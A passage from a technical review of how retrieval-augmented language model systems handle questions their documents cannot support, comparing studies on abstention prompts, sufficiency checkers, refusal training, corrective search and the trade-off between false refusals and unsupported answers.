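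Setiawan compared five policies. The first tells the model to answer using only the passages. The second adds that it should abstain if they don't contain enough information, and the third also asks it to reason about this before deciding. The last two add a second check, described below. The table gives averages over the three models and two datasets. False refusals are abstentions on questions that the same model answered correctly under the second policy when given supportive passages.

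| Policy | Answered, misleading passages | False refusals, degraded passages | False refusals, supportive passages | Answered, supportive passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention rule | 58.2% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 8.7% | 0% by definition | 79.3% |
| Instruction to reason first | 37.8% | 11.5% | 5.3% | 78.5% |
| Conflict check | 13.3% | 55.7% | 49.8% | 33.4% |
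| Entailment check | 14.0% | 51.4% | 31.0% | 54.7% |

With the instruction, no model answered more than 1.0% of the questions whose evidence was missing, on either dataset (the paper's introduction gives a looser limit of 3%). This condition most resembles the lithium question, so this is a very good result for near out-of-domain queries.

The instruction also suppressed some correct answers, which the 0% in the table does not show. With supportive passages, adding it changed 378 of 3,000 replies from answers to abstentions. Of those answers, 45.8% had been correct, so the instruction lost about 173 correct answers and avoided about 205 wrong ones.

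The instruction may have less effect than it seems to. Even without it, the models answered fewer than 4% of the questions with missing evidence, except for Phi on Natural Questions, at 26.7%. But under every policy the model had to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain", which is a strong hint that abstaining is allowed.

### One misleading passage

When one passage supported a wrong answer, the models instructed to abstain answered 41.6% of the questions. The rate ranged from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Of all the models' answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason first made little difference.

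Setiawan concludes that prompted abstention depends on whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct. The data support this, but it's debatable whether the models did anything wrong. The prompt told them to use only the passages, which contained a plausible answer, so the context was sufficient under the definition that Joren and colleagues use. The models also had little basis for rejecting that answer, since they answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly without passages. A misleading passage is most like the outdated leaflet that offers a booster to everyone over 50. Replacing the leaflet will fix the error, which a better instruction to abstain won't do.

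The conflict check tries to catch such errors by asking the model the same question again without passages. The system then follows these rules in order:

1. If the model abstained with the passages, the system abstains.
2. If the model abstained without the passages, or gave a confidence below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the answer based on the passages.
3. If the two answers share nearly all their words, the system keeps the answer based on the passages.
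4. Otherwise, the system abstains.

This cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but the system refused 49.8% of the questions that the model could answer correctly with supportive passages. The entailment check keeps the first two rules and uses a second model to test whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory. It refused fewer of the answerable questions (31.0%) and answered 14.0% of the misleading ones. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic baselines rather than methods to deploy.

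Both checks are also poorly suited to many knowledge bases. Organisations build RAG systems largely because their documents contain information that the model lacks or gets wrong. If the agency raises the booster age to 65 and updates its leaflet, but the model confidently answers 50 from its training data, the conflict check will suppress the correct answer. The conflict check is safest when the model's own answers are more reliable than the documents, which is when retrieval is least useful.

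The experiment covers only small models, compressed to run on a consumer graphics card, and short factual questions in English. It doesn't show how often larger and newer models would follow one misleading passage.

### Queries that the passages partly cover

The 1,000 questions each had a single answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested three-part questions when the reference material covers only some of the parts. One question asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the student needs, and whether an average of 70% is enough. Five such scenarios, each with six selections of material, gave 30 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged every part of every reply.

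The default prompt only described the passages as reference material. A second version added the instruction "Answer only from the reference material above" and told the model to point out any part of the question that the material doesn't cover.

| Measure | Claude Haiku 4.5, default → instructed | Llama 3.1 8B, default → instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% → 0% | 90% → 6% |
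| Covered parts needlessly left unanswered | 0% → 0% | 1% → 7% |
| Covered parts answered with an unsupported addition | 25% → 2% | 26% → 8% |

In Setiawan's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer than 4% of the questions with missing evidence, even without an abstention rule. Here it filled 90% of the gaps. The two experiments used different questions, but they also used different prompts, and Setiawan's baseline already restricted the model to the passages and offered "abstain" as an option. Developers should expect a model to fill gaps if they only give it documents, but they can prevent most of this, with little downside, by stating what the documents are for.

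Most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the material. For one question, the material stated that many job sites prohibit bots, and a model replied with an unqualified "No". In another, a model turned "most programmes require 6.5" into a required score of 6.5. A user would find such errors hard to spot because the reply stays close to the source.

These cases are also hard for automatic judges. When Mohammadi replaced the judge with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of covered parts with an unsupported addition rose from 2% to 17% for Claude and from 8% to 19% for Llama, on the same instructed replies. Gap-filling still dropped under the new judge, to 2% for Claude and 9% for Llama. One researcher wrote all 30 cases and did all the hand-labelling in this pilot, so the large effect of the instruction is much better established than any difference between the two models.

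### Refusing for the right reason

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that changes the kind of defect. It uses language models to alter answerable questions or their passages in 176 ways. The alterations introduce ambiguity, contradictions, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail, or a request for an opinion when the passages contain only facts. Each comes in three strengths. At the lowest, a competent model should still answer, and at the other two it should refuse and give a code for the reason.

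With a single document, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused correctly in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 47.4%. A refusal counts as correct only if the model names the right reason, so the failures include refusals that gave the wrong one, and the scores are lower than they would be in a test that only checked whether the model abstained.

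With a single document, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time, but it chose the right reason in just 54.1% of cases. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Across models, those that missed fewer defects generally refused more answerable questions (the correlation between missed and false refusals was −0.78). The answerable questions in this test all contained a subtle defect, so a model would presumably refuse fewer ordinary ones.

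Models recognised missing information, the defect closest to an out-of-domain query, most easily. They also used the code for missing information as a catch-all for other defects, especially ambiguity and the wrong level of detail. The overall scores therefore probably understate how well models would handle the lithium question. But replying that the information is missing would be wrong if a user asked about "the vaccine" and the leaflets described two.

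The prompt may account for some of the false refusals. Thakur and colleagues found that the RefusalBench prompt, which restricts the model to the supplied context, made models decline many answerable Minecraft questions. The models that Muhamed and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current systems.

### A separate sufficiency checker

A developer can have another model read the question and passages first and decide whether the passages are sufficient, instead of leaving that judgement to the generator. This checker does not write an answer, which removes the incentive to guess. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) adapts the method of Joren and colleagues into a short prompt that asks whether the documents contain "enough information for a diligent reader to derive a definitive answer". The model has to reply with yes or no.

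The Gemini 1.5 Pro labeller that Joren and colleagues built could make this decision. Its published precision and recall imply that it passed about 8% of the insufficient contexts and rejected about 6% of the sufficient ones. FLAMe, a smaller model with 24 billion parameters, also rejected about 6% of the sufficient contexts but passed about 19% of the insufficient ones.

The calculation used for gates applies here too. If 20% of queries retrieve insufficient passages, about 78% of the Gemini checker's rejections would be right, compared with about 23% if only 2% of queries do. A checker will usually see a higher share of insufficient passages than a gate sees of out-of-domain queries, because retrieval misses also produce insufficient passages. Rejecting a query after a retrieval miss is still a false refusal, since the knowledge base does contain the answer.

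FLAMe can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so Joren and colleagues cut each context into pieces of 1,600 tokens and accepted the context if any one piece was sufficient. Five passages of 512 tokens would need two pieces, and if the halves of the pregnancy guidance were in different pieces, the checker would reject a sufficient context.

*Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) shows a related failure in systems that score each passage separately and drop the weak ones. Suppose a parent asks, "Does the vaccine that schools offer contain gelatine?" One leaflet names the vaccine that schools offer, and another lists its ingredients without mentioning schools. The second leaflet contains the answer but can score lower because it looks less like the question. The paper tested three ways of scoring passages, including similarity and entailment (whether one text implies another), and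 all three gave higher scores to the paragraph that the question names. It proposes splitting the question into steps and scoring each passage against the relevant step, which raised the entailment score for a later step from 0.546 to 0.840.

### Trading coverage against accuracy

Joren and colleagues combine the checker's label with the model's own estimate of whether its answer is right, so that they keep some of the correct answers that models give from insufficient passages. For open models, they sample 20 answers to a question and ask the model five times whether the answer is correct. That many calls would cost too much for commercial models, so they ask those for the two most likely answers with a probability for each and keep the more probable one.

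A logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum into a probability, combines the signals. Joren and colleagues train it to predict wrong answers. Expressed as the chance that an answer is right, it has the form

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 c + \beta_2 s)$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence, $s$ is 1 if the checker rates the passages sufficient and 0 if not, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The system answers if the result reaches a chosen cut-off. With invented weights of $\beta_0 = -2$, $\beta_1 = 4$ and $\beta_2 = 1.5$ and a cut-off of 0.8, the system answers if the model's confidence is at least 0.47 when the passages are rated sufficient, or 0.85 when they aren't.

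A higher cut-off lowers coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, and usually raises selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. A medical assistant might accept low coverage for high accuracy, while a brainstorming tool might do the opposite.

Joren and colleagues compared the combined score with confidence alone at the same coverage. On HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency label improved selective accuracy by more than 5 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro at around 70% coverage, and by more than 10 for Gemma 27B at the coverage levels where its accuracy was highest. At 70% coverage, a gain of 5 points means between three and four more correct answers for every 100 questions. For Gemma on MuSiQue, where only 18.4% of all its answers were correct, the regression gave the label a weight of zero, and adding it produced no gain.

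The gain in selective accuracy doesn't show how many correct answers the system withholds. Gemini answered about 57% of all the HotpotQA questions correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that at 70% coverage it got 70% of the questions it answered right. Out of 100 questions, it would then answer 70 and get 49 right. By abstaining on the other 30, it would avoid about 22 wrong answers but lose about 8 correct ones.

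Selective answering, like a penalty for wrong answers, doesn't keep the generator within its knowledge base, because high confidence alone can let an answer through. That may be right for a general assistant. An agency that wants every answer to rest on its own guidance should withhold an answer whenever the passages are labeled insufficient, though this will also block some correct answers.

### Training a model to refuse

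Running a 24-billion-parameter checker to supervise a much smaller generator is wasteful, so Joren and colleagues also tried to build the judgement into the generator. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with passages. One version of the training data kept every correct answer. The others replaced 400 answers with "I don't know", either at random or only where the checker had rated the passages insufficient. The table gives the percentages of correct replies, abstentions and wrong replies, in that order.

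| Training | Llama, MuSiQue | Llama, HotPotQA | Mistral, MuSiQue | Mistral, HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 / 53.6 / 26.8 | 36.8 / 40.4 / 22.8 | 28.8 / 11.8 / 59.4 | 46.6 / 9.2 / 44.2 |
| Correct answers only | 29.2 / 31.4 / 39.4 | 39.4 / 27.6 / 33.0 | 31.4 / 0 / 68.6 | 43.4 / 0 / 56.6 |
| "I don't know" at random | 26.8 / 37.2 / 36.0 | 39.2 / 28.6 / 32.2 | 23.0 / 1.2 / 75.8 | 41.6 / 0.8 / 57.6 |
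| "I don't know" where insufficient | 25.0 / 38.8 / 36.2 | 38.0 / 30.4 / 31.6 | 23.0 / 2.2 / 74.8 | 41.2 / 2.0 / 56.8 |

Every trained model abstained less often than its untrained version and gave more wrong answers. Training that included "I don't know" examples still led to more abstention than training on correct answers alone. Mistral did worst, because training with these examples also left it with fewer correct answers.

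One possible explanation is the training data. The checker rated about 55% of the MuSiQue test contexts insufficient. If the training questions were similar, roughly 1,100 of the 2,000 had insufficient passages, and only 400 of these received the new target. The other roughly 700 would still have trained the model to answer without support.

Later work builds the training data more deliberately. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a model for banks. In 17,795 of its training examples (22%), a real customer's question is paired with related but insufficient passages and the reply "I don't know". *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) compares two ways of training a model to refuse. R-tuning finds the questions that the model answers wrongly and trains it to refuse them. In-context fine-tuning adds helpful and unhelpful passages to the training prompt and trains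 the model to refuse when it still lacks the knowledge to answer. The second method fits RAG better, because a model that learns to refuse whatever it didn't already know may also refuse when a passage supplies the answer.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates replies and training makes the replies that score well more likely. For half the training questions they make sure that the supporting passages are present, and for the other half they swap these for distracting ones. The distractors come from several retrievers, so that the model can't learn to spot an insufficient context just because it is off topic. The model has to either quote its evidence or declare that the evidence is insufficient, and its reward $R$ is

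$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{wrong format} \\ 0.5 & \text{right format, wrong decision} \\ 1.5 & \text{correctly declares the evidence insufficient} \\ 1.5 + R_c & \text{correctly uses the evidence} \end{cases}$$

where $R_c$ rises with the overlap between the model's quotation and answer and the reference versions. A false refusal therefore costs at least as much as a missed one. After declaring the evidence insufficient, the model may still offer an answer from memory with a warning, which earns no reward. Zhao and colleagues report that a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 2,000 annotated samples, achieved the best overall accuracy on two benchmarks. For the vaccine assistant, though, "the leaflets don't cover lithium, but it is probably fine" isn't really an abstention, and the agency might not want its users to read it.

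In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) give the clearest account of the drawbacks of refusals. They trained Qwen2.5 3B, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. On an answerable question, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and "I don't know" lost 1 point. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. The table shows how different versions did on the paper's own test.

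| Version | Refusals, unanswerable | False refusals, answerable | Correct answers, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Original model with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Worked examples only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| More worked examples, no reinforcement learning | 78.4% | 24.1% | 47.1% |
| Full training, no penalty for false refusals | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
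| Full training (Abstain-R1) | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Training without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

The original model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. Training reversed this and raised false refusals by only 1.6 percentage points. However, the model in the last row, which was trained without unanswerable questions, refused almost no answerable ones and got 67.5% of them right, about 10 points more than Abstain-R1. This suggests that learning to refuse considerably reduced Abstain-R1's accuracy on answerable questions, although Liang and colleagues conclude that the gains don't come at the expense of those questions.

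Removing the penalty for false refusals raised their rate from 20.4% to 36.2%, so the penalty matters. But the reward scheme still encourages guessing on answerable questions, where a wrong answer scores higher than "I don't know". A RAG system trained this way would learn to guess when the passages contain the answer but it can't work the answer out.

Abstain-R1's task also differs from RAG. Its questions lack a condition, contradict themselves, or ask for something that nobody knows. One gives an equation for $x$ and asks for the value of $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$. The model receives no retrieved passages and can find this gap by reading the question closely. The lithium question has no such flaw, and a reader can find the gap only by comparing the question with the leaflets.

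Even without that difference, the skill transferred only partly. Refusals rose by 58.7 percentage points on the main test, which draws on the same sources as the training data. On Abstain-QA, a benchmark that Liang and colleagues kept out of training, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, and false refusals rose from 15.3% to 16.8%.

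## Third view: search further or use the model's own knowledge

On the third view, a system should treat insufficient passages as a reason to look further. If the vaccine assistant answers "I don't know" to a question about the first trimester, the user gets no help, even though the answer in the guidance is yes. The answer may be elsewhere in the knowledge base, as it is here, or on a public website. The model may also be able to answer from its own knowledge, since models often answered correctly in the tests with insufficient context.

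### Searching the same knowledge base again

In the simplest design, a language model rewords the question and the system retrieves again. The model might change "Can I have it in the first trimester?" to "COVID-19 vaccine at any stage of pregnancy", which is much closer to the passage with the answer.

Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues (2026), in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation*, describe such a system at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility whose staff use it to search logbooks, repair records and technical documents. The system drafts an answer and scores the draft:

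$$s = 0.4\rho + 0.3g + 0.3c - 0.05n$$

Here $\rho$ is the relevance of the retrieved evidence, $g$ is how well the evidence supports the draft, $c$ is the draft's completeness, and $n$ is the number of names in the draft that the system can't verify in its database of equipment and faults. If $s$ is below 0.4, the system broadens the query and searches again, for up to two more rounds. It also searches again if the evidence is mostly irrelevant or the draft contains three unverified names. After the last round, the system returns its best draft. This draft may include a note that information is missing, but the loop has no step that makes the system abstain when the score is low.

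The score can also pass an unsupported draft. Suppose the assistant drafts "Lithium does not affect the vaccine" from the passages on blood thinners. With invented values of 0.6 for relevance, 0 for support and 0.9 for completeness, and one unverified name, the score is 0.24 + 0 + 0.27 − 0.05 = 0.46, which is above the threshold. A separate minimum for the support score $g$ would prevent this. In the facility's system, a smaller model also checks the draft's citations and can trigger one rewrite, so it might still catch the error.

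Sainju and colleagues tested the loop on 50 questions. Adding it to a system with keyword and dense search lowered the share of unsupported claims from 9.4% to 7.9% and raised the recall of essential facts from 65.5% to 66.1%. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only one of the 50 questions was unanswerable, so the test provides almost no evidence about abstention.

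*Fishing for Answers* (2025) found that a reworded query can drift away from what the user asked, especially if the original question was already clear. Searching with both the original and reworded queries improved results on the two simplest levels of question by 3.5%. *SoK* (2026), an overview of systems that search in several rounds, warns that a false claim in an early draft can affect later searches. For example, if lithium is described as a blood thinner in the first draft, the next search will bring back more passages on blood thinners, which seem to confirm the mistake.

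Some designs force an answer even when the search fails. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) repairs failed attempts by letting a model search for missing facts, but on the last turn its prompt instructs the model to answer immediately.

### Turning to the web

If the knowledge base lacks the answer, rewording can't help, but another source might. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, proposed an early and influential design that falls back on web search:

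1. A small evaluator model scores each retrieved passage between −1 and 1.
2. If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold, the system splits the passages into short strips and keeps the relevant ones.
3. If every passage scores below a lower threshold, the system discards them all, has ChatGPT turn the question into keywords, and searches the web.
4. In all other cases, the system combines the strips with web results.
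5. The generator answers from the resulting text.

No step abstains, and the tests on short questions count only correct answers, so they can't show how many unsupported answers the procedure adds.

On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people, places and works, the procedure raised accuracy from 50.5% to 54.9% with one generator and from 52.8% to 59.8% with another. Web results alone accounted for less than half of this gain. When Yan and colleagues gave the standard system web results for every question, its accuracy rose by 1.7 and 1.0 percentage points. Without the step that trims passages into strips, the corrective system scored 49.8% and 54.2%, close to the standard system's scores.

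*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) repeated the PopQA test with a different generator and with Wikipedia instead of Google. Without further search, the system answered 78.1% of questions correctly when the evaluator accepted a passage, and 19.3% when the evaluator was unsure. Adding Wikipedia search raised the second figure to 23.0%, or about 14 more correct answers. But accuracy over all 1,385 questions fell from 54.4% to 53.2%, so the system must have lost about 30 correct answers on the other questions. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the loss.

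When the evaluator rejected every passage and the model had to rely on memory, it answered 73% of questions about countries correctly but none of those about authors, composers or directors. The name of a person or place often suggests a country, but a book's title doesn't indicate who wrote it.

The evaluator is a weak point because it determines whether the system searches the web. Yan and colleagues trained it to recognise passages from the Wikipedia page about the question's subject, but those passages may not contain the answer. In nine examples that Yalavarthi examined, its scores depended mainly on matching names. It usually accepted a passage for questions about religion, yet the system answered only 5% of those questions correctly. An evaluator like this might accept a leaflet for the lithium question because the leaflet names the vaccine, and the system would then not search the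 web. It would almost certainly accept the outdated booster leaflet.

### Deciding during generation

Other systems use the generator to determine whether to search. As Yalavarthi describes them, Self-RAG trains a model to write special markers that call for retrieval and assess the retrieved passages, while FLARE retrieves when the model's confidence drops as it writes. FLARE would not search if the generator were confidently wrong about lithium. Self-RAG depends on its training. Yan and colleagues measured 29.0% accuracy on PopQA when they used it with a model that hadn't learned the markers, compared with 50.5% for standard RAG.

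Newer search agents choose at each turn whether to search again or finish. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning with the same all-or-nothing scoring as most benchmarks, so an agent has no reason to abstain after a failed search. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, reward abstention by an amount that depends on the question. They first estimate the probability $p$ that an ordinary agent answers it correctly, then set the basic reward for abstaining to

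$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is a "courage" factor. For a question with $p = 0.3$, the reward is 0.7 if $\gamma = 1$ but only 0.21 if $\gamma = 0.2$. In the second case, the agent does better by answering, since its expected score is 0.3. A further adjustment changes the reward during training if the agent abstains too often or too rarely.

With no reward for abstaining, the agent answered 552 of every 1,000 questions correctly and 436 wrongly, and declined 12. With $\gamma = 0.2$, it answered 529 correctly and 279 wrongly, and declined 192, so it gave 23 fewer correct answers and 157 fewer wrong ones. The reward has to be set carefully, because a fixed reward of just 0.05 made an agent without prior search training decline 99.9% of questions. The test questions came from sets of answerable questions, so the results show that an agent can learn to stop when it is likely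 to fail, but not that it can recognise when no source has the fact.

### Choosing between passages and memory

A system can also use the model's own knowledge. *Astute RAG* (2024) prompts the model to write passages from memory, or fewer or none if it has little relevant knowledge, and adds these to the retrieved passages. The system then has to decide which source to rely on.

*After Retrieval, Before Generation* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of 36,266 multiple-choice questions built around that decision. Each question comes with a retrieved passage and a text representing the model's own knowledge, and "I don't know" is one of the options. The last two columns show how often the paper's method, BRIDGE, gave the right response with each of two generators.

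| Retrieved passage | Model's knowledge | Right response | GPT-3.5 | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Use both | 94.7% | 94.3% |
| Falsified | Correct | Use the model's knowledge | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Correct | Outdated or missing | Use the passage | 75.4% | 90.9% |
| Falsified | Outdated or missing | Refuse | 50.8% | 61.6% |

BRIDGE first estimates how far the question depends on retrieval, $r$, and how far on the model's knowledge, $g = 1 - r$. It writes ten new versions of the question and divides them between the retriever and the model in that proportion. It then measures how well the newly retrieved passages agree with the original one ($S_{\text{ext}}$) and how well the model's new answers agree with its original knowledge ($S_{\text{int}}$). If the passages and the model's knowledge largely agree with each other, BRIDGE uses both. Otherwise it computes a trust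 score for each source:

$$T_{\text{ext}} = r\,[S_{\text{ext}} + (1 - S_{\text{int}})] \qquad T_{\text{int}} = g\,[S_{\text{int}} + (1 - S_{\text{ext}})]$$

If $T_{\text{int}}$ is higher than $T_{\text{ext}}$, BRIDGE uses the model's knowledge when the score is above 0.5 and refuses when it isn't. If $T_{\text{ext}}$ is at least as high, BRIDGE uses the passages when the score is 1.1 or more and refuses when it is below 0.5. For scores in between, it writes new questions and tries again, and after three unsuccessful cycles it refuses.

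Ordinary RAG refused too rarely. About 28% of the test questions called for refusal, but GPT-3.5 refused only 5.8% of all questions and Qwen 9.5%. BRIDGE's decision rules clearly matter, since without them its rate of correct refusals fell to 7.9% with GPT-3.5 and 19.3% with Qwen. BRIDGE's overall refusal rates are less trustworthy, because Dai and colleagues report 33.3% and 32.3%, while the accuracies in the table allow at most 23% and 21%.

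The study also provides little evidence about missing answers, because the passages in its refusal cases contain a false answer rather than no answer. BRIDGE measures whether texts agree, and texts can agree without supporting an answer. For the lithium question, both searches might return passages on blood thinners, giving an $S_{\text{ext}}$ of 0.7, while the model's answers vary, giving an $S_{\text{int}}$ of 0.3. If $r$ is 0.8, then $T_{\text{ext}} = 0.8 \times 1.4 = 1.12$, and BRIDGE relies on passages that never mention lithium. In two of the four cases, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the "model's knowledge" from the correct answer. The test therefore measures how well a system chooses between two supplied texts, and a real model may be much worse at judging its own memory.

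### Recovered answers and lost abstentions

A fair test of further search should count both the correct answers it recovers and the unsupported ones it adds. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, with and without access to Wikipedia search. About half the questions were unanswerable because they asked about unknown facts (such as the winner of the 2030 World Cup), rested on a false premise, or were too vague. With search, the models correctly answered an average of 68.8% of the answerable questions, up from 55.5%, but abstained on 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%.

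One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of the drop in abstentions. Its abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the average for the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2%. Those eight answered 70.7% of the answerable questions correctly with search, up from 58.0%. If 200 of 1,000 queries were unanswerable, search would give each of them, on average, about 100 more correct answers and about 5 more failures to abstain. Search would then be worth using unless an unsupported answer does more than about 20 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

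These figures compare search with no search. Further searching improves accuracy less and still reduces abstention. When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini search up to 19 times, much of the improvement in correct answers came with the first search and none came after about the seventh, but abstention kept falling. When Thakur and colleagues allowed up to two extra retrieval rounds, correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, while accuracy changed little. For six models, switching from Wikipedia to the open web raised correct answers from 71.4% to 72.3% and lowered abstentions from 50.2% to 46.5%. On the same 1,000 queries, that would mean about 7 more correct answers and 7 more failures to abstain.

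Instructions can recover some of the lost abstentions. Telling the six models to consider abstaining raised their abstention rate with Wikipedia search from 50.2% to 60.2%, but lowered correct answers by 1.5 percentage points. Models also abstained at least 89% of the time when every retrieved document indicated that the question was unanswerable. Such documents are rare, since a leaflet seldom states what it doesn't cover. Adding synthetic ones to the corpus raised abstention by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the retriever ranked them low.

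### The lithium question in each design

The designs differ in how they handle the lithium question and in what makes them stop.

| Design | What happens | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Reword and search again | It finds more passages on medicines but none on lithium. | After a fixed number of rounds, with its best draft |
| Corrective RAG | It searches the web unless the evaluator accepts a leaflet. | After one web search, with an answer |
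| FLARE | It searches only if the generator becomes unsure. | When the generator finishes writing |
| Agent with a reward for abstaining | It searches until it chooses to answer or abstain. | At that choice, which may be an abstention |
| BRIDGE | It compares passages with the model's memory. | When it trusts a source, or with a refusal |

Rewording the pregnancy question can help the system find the answer because the guidance contains it, but this won't work for the lithium question because the leaflets don't mention lithium. The web probably has an answer, but the agency hasn't checked it. The page might concern another vaccine or follow another country's rules, and searching would tell a commercial search company that someone is asking about a psychiatric drug.

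The agency could restrict the search to approved sites, such as the national medicines regulator's. Yan and colleagues similarly preferred Wikipedia to less reliable pages. But the approved sites are in effect a larger knowledge base, and the system still needs a way to respond when none of them mentions lithium.

### Labels and people

Defenders of the third view can reply that users don't need the agency to vouch for everything if they know where an answer comes from. The assistant could write: "Our leaflets do not mention lithium. The following comes from the model's general knowledge, and nobody at the agency has checked it." This gives the user more information than a refusal and is more honest than an unlabelled answer.

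Operators can't assume that a product will do this by default. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested three commercial systems on questions that their knowledge bases didn't cover. Gemini answered in 53 of 54 trials, OpenAI's system in 12 and CustomGPT.ai in 9. The paper attributes the risk mainly to each product's policy on when to answer, rather than to a defect in the generator.

A model that labels the sources of its own sentences may attribute information from its training to a leaflet. The software can avoid this by generating the answer from the model's own knowledge in a separate call, with no passages in the prompt, and adding the label itself.

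Whether users can act on the label is a harder problem. A pharmacist could judge an unchecked statement about lithium, but a patient asks because she can't judge it herself. Xie and colleagues and Dai and colleagues score the models' answers but don't measure what readers do with them, so their results can't settle this. Researchers could test it by showing people the same answers with and without a label and counting how many check with a pharmacist.

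The assistant could also hand the question to a pharmacist, along with the searches it tried and the passages it found. She can consult other sources, and the agency can vouch for her reply and add it to the knowledge base, so that the next person who asks about lithium gets a supported answer. At five minutes each, the 680 queries that the very good gate flagged out of 10,000 would take her about 57 hours. Searching the leaflets again first would keep many retrieval misses out of her queue. The midwives in Zanzibar who use Ren's assistant may have no specialist to ask.

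## How often systems answer without support, and why studies disagree

The number of unsupported answers an assistant gives depends on the share of its queries that are out of domain and the share of those that it answers instead of abstaining. If 2% of 10,000 queries are out of domain and the assistant answers half of them, it gives 100 unsupported answers. If 20% are out of domain, the same assistant gives 1,000. Most studies of abstention measure only the share of out-of-domain queries that the assistant answers.

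### Out-of-domain queries in real traffic

Benchmarks don't measure how often users ask questions the knowledge base can't support, because benchmark designers choose the proportion of such questions. Li and colleagues made half their test queries unsupported, and Thakur and colleagues made 30% of theirs unanswerable. Estimating how often these questions occur in practice requires data on what real users ask.

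In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) paired retrieved documents with 491 real queries from the logs of Chinese enterprise systems in six fields, including energy, medicine and law. They had 486 cases before they created any artificially. In 447 of these, irrelevant documents were mixed in with useful ones, and in 27 the documents contradicted one another. In the other 12, or about 2.5%, the documents were on the right topic but lacked the evidence for an answer.

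This is a weak estimate for real traffic. The researchers filtered the logs and removed poor cases, so the 486 aren't a random sample. They also judged only the retrieved documents, so some of the 12 may be retrieval misses. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) cites an earlier finding that retrieval misses accounted for 50–74% of the questions annotators had marked unanswerable in TyDi QA, another question set.

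Miao and colleagues are also inconsistent about how common gaps are. They call gaps sparse in natural logs, but in a table note they say they added artificial cases to reflect realistic deployments, which raised the share of gaps to 23.1%. Raising the share from 2.5% to 23.1% would multiply the number of unsupported answers by about nine. A random sample of queries, checked by people who search the whole knowledge base, would narrow this range, but none of the benchmarks compared below includes one.

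### A test built on a changing game

Thakur and colleagues built *DeclineCraft* from the wiki of the video game Minecraft, because the game keeps gaining items whose properties nobody can work out from older pages. Their knowledge base is the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, with 2,642 pages cut into 11,612 passages. The 300 unanswerable questions concern facts from pages that people created later. They made each question in four steps:

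1. A language model reads three random passages from the old wiki and writes a short scenario about a player.
2. An embedding model finds passages related to the scenario, in the old wiki for an answerable question and in the new pages for an unanswerable one.
3. The first model picks a fact from one of these passages and adds a question about it to the scenario. For an unanswerable question, the fact must be missing from the most similar old passages.
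4. A second model checks whether the old wiki supports an answer.

The researchers then read all the unanswerable questions themselves and replaced 21 malformed ones.

The scenario makes abstention harder because it leads the retriever to passages the scenario was based on. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the five retrieved passages include at least one of these. When the researchers removed the scenarios, the average abstention rate of ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%. Tests that use questions without scenarios may therefore overstate how often a system abstains when users describe their situation first.

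A fact that is missing from the wiki could still be in a model's training data. To check this, the researchers asked the models the unanswerable questions without retrieval and graded the answers against the new pages. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%, but its training data end in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed, so it must have guessed from older rules of the game. No model with an undisclosed cut-off date did better, so there was no sign that the models had seen the answers. The 19.8% score also shows that guesses about unsupported facts can be right about a fifth of the time.

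In response to the question about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B denied the premise, Llama 3.3 70B invented a value when it had no passages, and Gemma 4 31B abstained. Only Gemma's reply counts as a correct abstention.

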